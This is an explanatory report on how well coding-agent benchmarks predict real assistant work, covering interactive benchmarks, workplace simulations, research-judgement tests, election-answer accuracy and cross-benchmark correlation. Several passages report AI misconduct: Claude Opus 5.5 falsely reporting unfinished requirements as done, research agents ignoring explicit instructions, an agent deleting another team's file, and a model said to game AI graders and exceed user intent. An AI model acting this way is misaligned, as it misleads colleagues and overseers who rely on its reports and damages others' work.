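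Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in a single turn (31.9%). GPT-6 Astra was ahead by the eighth turn with 81.9%, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. These scores rise because the agents start with incomplete information and get more facts and more attempts as they go. SWE-Interact instead compares working through a conversation with working from complete instructions, so the two results do not conflict.

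A buyer who wants to know which model is best would get a different answer depending on how many corrections the buyer is willing to make. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that falls with each turn. If an agent fixes the bug after k turns out of a maximum of K, it earns:

(K + 1 − k) / K

With a limit of eight turns, a fix on the first turn earns 1, on the third 0.75 and on the eighth 0.125. A turn spent only on asking a question counts as half a turn. By this measure, Opus 5 came first, Fable 5.1 second and GPT-6 Astra fourth. Opus 5 was also one of the two models that judged the attempts, which could have favoured it. However, test results took priority over the judges' opinions, and a model from another company reviewed each verdict.

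The third benchmark, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), measures the user's effort separately. It uses 109 tasks rebuilt from recordings of real people working with coding agents. A simulated user is given the original person's goals and steps in only when the new agent's work calls for it. A model judge grades the final code against a fixed rubric, and a second measure records how much correction the agent needed. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

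Those 109 tasks came from 11,260 recorded sessions, so fewer than 1% were kept. The researchers removed sessions with too little repository information to reconstruct, and sessions mainly for managing pull requests, sorting incoming issues or deploying software to live systems. Excluding such work was reasonable because an isolated test environment cannot easily reproduce it. But even a benchmark built from real sessions therefore leaves out sorting bug reports, the job that Ganhotra's imaginary engineering director wanted to hand over.

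### A simulated workplace

An employee may have to collect requirements from several people who each know only some of them. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, where an agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and reading the company's records, some of which contradict each other.

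According to Cornelißen's German article on the benchmark, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), an assignment's reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, and an agent has eight hours to finish. About six colleagues hold the decisive information for a typical assignment. As in SWE-bench, an assignment counts as complete only if every hidden test passes.

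| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the information they had.

The distance between 63% of tests and 8% of assignments comes partly from the scoring rule. Suppose that an assignment has m tests and that an agent passes each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of completing the assignment is then qᵐ, which falls quickly as the number of tests grows:

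| Chance of passing each test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 79% | 30.8% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |

Even an agent that passed 95% of the tests would leave most of the 20-test assignments unfinished. Agents can therefore do a good deal of useful work and still have a completion rate of only 8%. Readers who saw only that rate would underestimate the agents, while those who saw only the 63% would overestimate them, since a company cannot release a payment system in which a third of the required functions fail.

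Real tests are not independent, because one missing requirement can make several fail together. Xuan reports that when GPT-6 Astra received every requirement at the start, its share of passed tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79%. But it completed no more assignments than before, because at least one test still failed in nearly every assignment. Asking better questions about the requirements would therefore not be enough to get more assignments completed.

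Claude Opus 5.5 directed its first question on a topic to the right colleague 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen explains that this was partly because colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and in 153 of 450 such cases it never asked again. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% concerned a requirement the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly.

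Opus 5.5's reports were also unreliable. It told its colleagues that it had finished 826 requirements, but 255 of these (31%) failed their tests. What an agent says about its work doesn't affect its score on an ordinary benchmark, but in a company, a colleague might rely on such a claim and release the software.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and people may answer differently. A human colleague might remind the agent about an unanswered question, or might be slower and less helpful than the simulation. The detailed analysis covers only one agent, and another model classified its behaviour. The finding that completions did not rise with full instructions is more reliable, because it depends on test results and not on how well the simulation imitates people.

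### Programmers' speed in practice

Companies usually buy coding agents to help their programmers get more done, and the most direct way to check whether the agents help is to measure the programmers' work. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, which found that AI tools slowed them down. The result surprised METR and outside experts, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

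Work that tests do not measure could explain part of the difference. METR drew the 18 issues in its August 2025 pilot from the same trial, and every patch it reviewed still needed work from a person. The reviewers expected that work to take an average of 42 minutes per patch, including patches that had failed the tests, compared with about 78 minutes that people had spent on the original tasks.

On those figures, repairing an agent's patch would take a little over half as long as doing the task from scratch, so repairs alone cannot account for the slowdown. A developer also has to write instructions, wait for the agent, read unfamiliar code and decide whether to trust it, and sometimes ends up starting again. The reviewers may also have underestimated the repair time, since they compared each patch with a finished human solution and did not have to make the repairs.

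The trial tested the tools of early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the strongest coding models, and its participants knew their projects well. A newcomer might have gained more from the same tools, because an agent can search unfamiliar code quickly, while a long-time maintainer often knows where to look. Current agents are far more capable, so the slowdown does not reliably estimate their effect. The trial still shows that a model can solve about half of a benchmark's tasks without saving skilled programmers any time.

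## What coding tasks leave out of assistant work

Programming dominates the benchmarks for AI agents, although only a small part of the workforce programs for a living. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) measured this imbalance by comparing 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in all, to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. The benchmarks included coding tests such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, as well as tests of office software use, online shopping, travel planning and science.

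### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

Most of the testing effort went into computer and mathematical occupations, chiefly programming, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Three other fields got very little, although most of the work in them happens on a computer:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
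| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Physical work therefore cannot explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think it exists mainly because benchmark designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to check.

The tasks also require a narrow range of skills. Two of the 41 work activities in the database, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks. Weighted by their importance in each job, they represent 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment. Activities that involve other people, such as coordinating, advising and managing, are part of most jobs but barely appear in the benchmarks.

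SWE-bench covers about 3 of the database's 23 job families, and SWE-bench Pro covers about 4. GDPval, a set of professional assignments, covers about 11 with only 220 tasks, so a benchmark can be broad without being large. All 43 benchmarks together cover about 13 families, though a family counts as covered even if only one task belongs to it.

To sort the tasks, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each instruction and a list of the database's categories, and had it pick every field and activity that applied. They sampled the larger benchmarks to save money, which left 10,288 tasks.

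An instruction alone doesn't always make clear which field a task belongs to. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject, or to computing because someone has to program it. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-5's classifications about nine times in ten. The paper describes this check inconsistently, once with two annotators and 90 tasks, and once with three annotators and 20 tasks from every benchmark. Errors at that rate could explain a gap this wide only if they were concentrated in a few fields.

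The shares in the table are out of 19,179 examples, more than the number of tasks sampled, probably because a task counts once for each field it involves. If so, fewer than 60 tasks involved law.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because Wang and colleagues included only those in which an agent acts in an interactive environment. They acknowledge that many neglected fields already have simpler tests of single steps. Researchers test models on legal questions, as in *LexRubric* and *JudgmentBench*, but seldom test whether an agent can complete a whole piece of legal work.

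Employment is also only a rough guide to what an assistant should be able to do. Software is useful in almost every field, so better programming can speed up other work. And people use assistants outside their jobs, for example to find out how to vote.

Wang and colleagues also examined records of agents working on these benchmarks. They measured a task's complexity by the number of meaningful steps it took, and defined an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it still succeeds often enough:

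autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps, and H is the rate the user requires, such as 80%. Agents did best at self-contained activities such as reasoning and producing output, and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the records contain little evidence about longer work in most fields.

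### How gradable tasks differ from real ones

Even a benchmark made up entirely of legal work could miss much of what lawyers do if a computer had to grade it. In January 2026, a METR researcher listed several ways in which the organisation's own tasks differ from real work:

- They need little context. Someone new to a project can do them without knowing its history.
- Their goals are well defined.
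- They are less messy than real work.
- They are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration.
- None involves a conversation with a person over several turns.

The last two make long time horizons hard to interpret. A model with a three-year time horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. METR's tasks don't test which is true, because none of them includes a manager.

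There may also be selection bias. The METR researcher explains that designers mostly build tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two. Work that models seem unlikely to manage until much later is less likely to be included.

These simplifications remove work that a real request would require. In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks an assistant to write to the landlord about a broken boiler. A benchmark version might specify the letter's length, the repair to request and the deadline. The tenant has mentioned none of these, may also want a rent reduction, and has to keep living in the landlord's building. The assistant has to find out what the tenant wants, choose an approach and a suitable tone, get the law right, and avoid sending anything too soon.

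Tests can keep more of this difficulty by using an organisation's actual work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capabilities. The trial reflects one employer's work and expectations, and a draft that falls short of them may still save someone time.

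### Working out what the user wants

A model given complete instructions never has to decide whether to ask a question. Results on SWE-Interact suggest how much this omission matters in software. Two leading models solved only about half as many tasks when the requirements came out gradually in conversation.

A model can also misread a request without detecting that anything is unclear. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. He also says it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and often does more than the user intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

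This is one writer's judgement, made ten days after the model's release, and Mowshowitz reports that some users like the model. An agent can avoid forbidden shortcuts and still misunderstand the request, so the judgement doesn't necessarily contradict Gray Swan's tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model. If the tenant wanted a friendly reminder, a ten-page legal threat would be a failure even though the assistant had broken no rule.

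### Choosing between defensible options

Many requests have several reasonable answers, and the user needs help choosing. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord could write a polite letter, withhold rent or complain to the council, and no test suite can establish which is wisest. Scientists face the same problem when they have to decide which ideas deserve months of work before anyone knows how they will turn out.

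*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers separately scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

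The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong on general agent benchmarks, scored close to 50%.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that fits the question perfectly can still be a poor use of a year.

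TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points when it disagreed with them. The filtering also removed the pairs on which experts were most divided. The 77% therefore estimates how well people do on fairly clear cases, and is weak evidence of how well they do on the close calls where advice is most useful.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with the research that human communities go on to pursue. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, the models fell well short. They could find the general directions a community was working on, but had more trouble turning those directions into the concrete approaches that researchers chose.

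*IdeaTaste* offers some evidence against the objection that this method penalises originality. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the ideas, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst. Experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but the result gives no sign that the models had found good opportunities that everyone else had missed.

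Users also need an assistant to point out weaknesses in their plans. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests this with 1,099 research proposals and the soundness scores that reviewers gave them. On a subset that experts judged again from the proposals alone, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal as sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones as unsound.

With a more aggressive prompt, the same model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may be better judges. Still, a tenfold change from a different prompt suggests that the model did not apply a consistent standard. For the user, such leniency has much the same effect as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't measure sycophancy, because flattery doesn't affect whether code passes the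 tests.

### A week of open-ended research

Judging a proposal takes minutes, but a research project requires many such judgements in a row, with nobody to supply the right answer along the way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". An agent investigates the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the result. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

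They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. For each one, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, additional computing power for experiments and full use of the internet. The authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
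|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both were clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, the part of the project most like a coding benchmark, without human help. They had also understood the questions and proposed directions close to those of the original authors, which fits the finding in *IdeaTaste* that models have less trouble with directions than with concrete approaches.

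The agents went wrong afterwards, when they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand and then treated the ideas as disproved. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standards. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

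The agents benefited less from criticism than they should have. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results when they needed to redesign the research. Rewording cannot repair a badly designed experiment the way a coding agent can often fix a failing test by continuing to edit.

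The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AI reviewers reached the same verdict. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

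Anonymous peer review would remove the bias, and some AI-written papers have passed it. But peer review is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

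### Writing for a reader

Test suites don't measure how clearly a model explains its work, which matters to anyone who has to use the work. In the shadow evaluations, clarity was among the weakest points. The reviewers found the writing dense and had trouble telling what was important. In the blinded review for *IdeaTaste*, however, the models' proposals came closest to human papers in presentation.

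The length of the work may explain part of the difference. A proposal has to present one idea, while a paper about a six-day project has to leave out most of what happened. A model that writes a good paragraph may still be poor at deciding which results a reader needs.

Tact depends on the reader as well as the text. Firm wording that would suit a letter to a large property company might offend a landlord who lives downstairs. Of the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' collection, only Sotopia and STSS deal mainly with social behaviour.

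### True statements and justified confidence

A program can run correctly even when the accompanying explanation is false. In SWE-CoWork, the tests revealed that Claude Opus 5.5 had falsely reported work as finished. When someone asks for information, the answer consists entirely of statements, and a person or another program has to check each one.

Questions about voting make a good test because the answers matter and usually have an official source. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI services before the US midterm elections in November. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, asked each service about every candidate in 63 close races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

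In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's were outdated or wrong. Across all questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error.

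Claude's error rate is striking because Claude models are among the leaders on most of the coding benchmarks described above. But the study compared whole services, and a service's search tools and settings can affect its answers as much as its model does, so the study does not show that Claude's model knew less about elections than rival models.

Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers to voting questions incomplete or outdated. That figure includes incomplete answers, so the lower October figure is not evidence of improvement.

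A service can also avoid errors by not answering. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A score based only on the answers given would not reflect this difference, even though voters who get no answer still need the information.

AI companies publish their own figures for how often their models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and these figures can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% after publication, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI later restored the original numbers. The new model hallucinated about a third as often as the old one by the original figures, and about a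 fifth as often by the temporary ones. A reader without access to the test could not tell which figures were right.

Since no assistant is always right, users also need to know when to doubt it. A model is well calibrated if the statements it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true about 80% of the time. One common measure is the Brier score, which for a single prediction is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gave 99% to an event that did not happen scores 0.98, while one that gave it 51% scores 0.26.

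A failed patch lowers the pass rate equally whether the model warned that it might be wrong or said confidently that it worked. In TASTE, models do give a probability that each proposal is the better one, but the scoring keeps only which proposal they favoured, so 51% and 99% count the same.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Coding benchmarks run in a sandbox that the grading software can reset after every attempt. A patch that leaves a bug in place and one that would destroy a customer's data both score zero, though the second would be far worse outside the sandbox. One of Gray Swan's agents deleted another team's file, and an assistant that emails a tenant's angry first draft to the landlord cannot take it back.

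The METR researcher points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when failures have serious consequences and are hard to detect. METR's time horizons assume only a 50% success rate, so people cannot use them to tell which tasks are safe to delegate. Longer time horizons also may not reduce supervision proportionally. A more capable agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

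Measuring very high reliability takes far more tasks than most benchmarks have. The METR researcher estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If a model's true success rate is 99%, the chance that it completes 300 independent tasks without a failure is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

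A perfect run on 300 tasks is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds more than 99% of the time, but only on tasks like those in the test. Variety matters because a serious mistake may come from a situation that no designer thought to include.

The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to fall short of 99% reliability. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified.

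## Whether models that score well on code do other work well

Coding benchmarks leave out most of what people ask of an assistant, but test scores can predict abilities the test doesn't measure. For example, an employer may hire a graduate because of good exam results, even though the job involves no exams. A coding score is useful even to people who never program if models that fix bugs well also tend to write good letters and give sound advice.

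### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI used rank correlation to compare how 17 benchmarks rank models. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

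If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that for two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on the first benchmark will also score higher on the second about three times in four.

Skill at programming can also help directly with other kinds of work, because an agent can clean up a spreadsheet, draw a chart or build a 3D model by writing a script. When the Center for AI Safety tested models on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, it ran them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two products made for programmers, and added a tool for operating graphical software. Programming skill probably helps less with tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord.

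### A general factor and what remains

Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a common factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to 39 language models from 2019 to 2025, treating each as a person who has taken 14 tests. Krakauer points out that general intelligence in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, so a model doesn't have it merely because it can do many things.

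Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding such common factors. Epoch AI used a close relative, principal component analysis, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The method combines each model's scores into a weighted sum:

component = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the model's scores on n benchmarks, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The method sets the weights so that the sum captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If scores on the different benchmarks were unrelated, no single sum would capture much of that variation. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

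In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, for example 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI interprets this component as general capability.

The second component was much smaller, only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video questions and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models, which may make the pattern look clearer than it is.

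Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. To get an index for software or mathematics, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates C using only that field's benchmarks. A model with a general index of 155 and a math index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

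The separate indices show some differences between fields. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude had done better on software than expected from their general index. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math indices of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general ones.

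The ranking of two leading models can be different on software than it is overall. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164, but on software alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These gaps are small, and the estimates change. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart listed Fable 5.1's general index as 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points above Lee's figure.

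A common factor has at least two possible explanations. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but companies work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but the difference matters to someone with an unusual need, such as advice on an obscure area of law. A model that is good at code would probably also give good advice there in a deep world, but in a contingent world it might do so only if its developer had worked on that area. Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

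### How a high correlation can mislead

The correlation between scores on two benchmarks depends on which models are compared. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2020 at almost anything, because companies trained it with far more computing power and data, and better methods. Including both models therefore raises the correlation, even if the benchmarks measure quite different abilities.

The scores in this table are invented:

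| Model | Release | Coding score | Coding rank | Legal score | Legal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 4% | 8 | 12% | 8 |
| B | 2022 | 20% | 7 | 25% | 7 |
| C | 2023 | 35% | 6 | 41% | 6 |
| D | 2024 | 52% | 5 | 54% | 5 |
| E | 2026 | 78% | 4 | 67% | 3 |
| F | 2026 | 80% | 3 | 71% | 1 |
| G | 2026 | 82% | 2 | 65% | 4 |
| H | 2026 | 84% | 1 | 69% | 2 |

The rank correlation across all eight models is 0.88, and the better coder is also better at law in 25 of the 28 possible pairs. But few people in 2026 would choose between model A and model H. Among the four models from 2026, the correlation is 0. The better coder is better at law in three of the six pairs, so a buyer who used coding scores to choose between two of these models for legal work would do no better than chance.

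Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which helps explain why they correlate so well with other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. The median correlation of 0.73 is good evidence that newer and larger models are better at most things, but much weaker evidence about which of this year's leading models is best at law.

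### Other kinds of coding

A coding score that predicts anything beyond its own benchmark should predict performance on other coding tasks, particularly in the same repository. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this on Django, the largest single source of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They took 359 methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) and, in separate tasks, asked models to write a whole method from its description, complete a half-written method, and find and repair a method that the researchers had broken. They graded the answers with Django's own tests.

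The researchers compared open models with versions that other developers had trained further on bug-fixing sessions. They also tested every model on LiveCodeBench's self-contained puzzles. The table covers one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and four versions built on it, with SWE-bench Verified scores taken from their developers' reports:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
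|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4% | 67.4% | 58.2% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% | 66.6% | 48.8% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 66.6% | 55.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |

Shibaev and colleagues compared seven further-trained models with the original model on four tests, and found 18 scores below the original's and 10 above. The original model has by far the lowest score on SWE-bench Verified but the highest on completing and repairing methods. The best model on SWE-bench Verified is the worst on LiveCodeBench. Many of the changes are small, and a 60% score on 359 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Some of the large drops came from models that no longer followed the format instructions. OpenHands LM, for example, sometimes failed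 to follow them.

In the same data, the original Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored below the 32-billion-parameter version on all five tests. The ranking of two models of equal size depended on the test. Qwen3-32B scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 7.0% for the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and was far ahead on LiveCodeBench, but it completed only 43.5% of the Django methods, against 60.2% for the older model. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that benchmarks detect large differences in ability but are a poor guide to choosing between models with similar scores.

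Predicting other skills from coding scores is hard in this case because the developers had trained these versions for the kind of work that SWE-bench tests. Leading companies train their models on many kinds of task, so those models' coding scores may be a better sign of general skill. The models in the study are also small and old by current standards. Shibaev and colleagues ran them without an agent harness, which could put a model trained to work as an agent at a disadvantage.

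Benchmarks with similar names can also contain quite different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, examined the reference solutions to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, two made up mostly of bug fixes and three of new features. They described each solution in three ways:

- **Spread** is how widely the change reaches across the project's files and folders.
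- **Novelty** is the number of lines added divided by the number added and removed. A patch that adds four lines and removes two has a novelty of 4/6, or about 0.67.
- **Centrality** reflects how much other code is connected to the changed code, how often programmers have recently edited it and how complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, and the two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three. The feature benchmarks differed partly because their designers made the tasks differently. FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions, while in FeatureBench the agent must restore working code that the designers deleted.

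Shayanfar and colleagues then ran six combinations of model and harness on all the tasks. With every combination, the solved tasks tended to involve code that was less spread out and less central than the code in the unsolved ones. A company whose typical change affects many connected parts of an old system may therefore get worse results than a benchmark score suggests. The associations were modest, all the tasks were in Python, and more than half came from one benchmark, FEA-Bench.

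Programmers also do much besides writing patches. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, describes a 2024 study in which 26 engineers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on real projects. They reported saving about a third of their time on average, with the largest savings on documentation and the smallest on reorganising code and on debugging, which is close to what SWE-bench tests. In January 2025, Reiter knew of no data on whether a high SWE-bench score predicts this kind of benefit.

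### From software to other fields

METR's time horizons give a way to compare quite different fields, because they measure every task by how long it takes a person. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the chance that a model completes a task depends on how long the task is compared with the model's horizon. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the formula is:

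P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, the average in METR's software tasks, a model completes about 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and about 14% of those eight times as long.

METR applied this model to existing benchmarks in several fields. In software, science questions and math contests, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were much shorter, around two years behind, but were growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

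Models may have had short horizons in screen work because they had trouble with the controls, and skill at writing code does little to make up for that. OSWorld, which introduced one of the screen-based benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

These curves follow whichever models were best in each field, so they show that the fields advanced at similar rates, but not that the best model at coding was also the best at science. The estimates are also rough, because most of the benchmarks had only overall scores published, and METR had to assume the value of β for those. METR also notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test.

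METR still holds, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that other fields have similar trends but different horizons, and it predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude. Even a single horizon is hard to measure precisely. In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its mostly software-related tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

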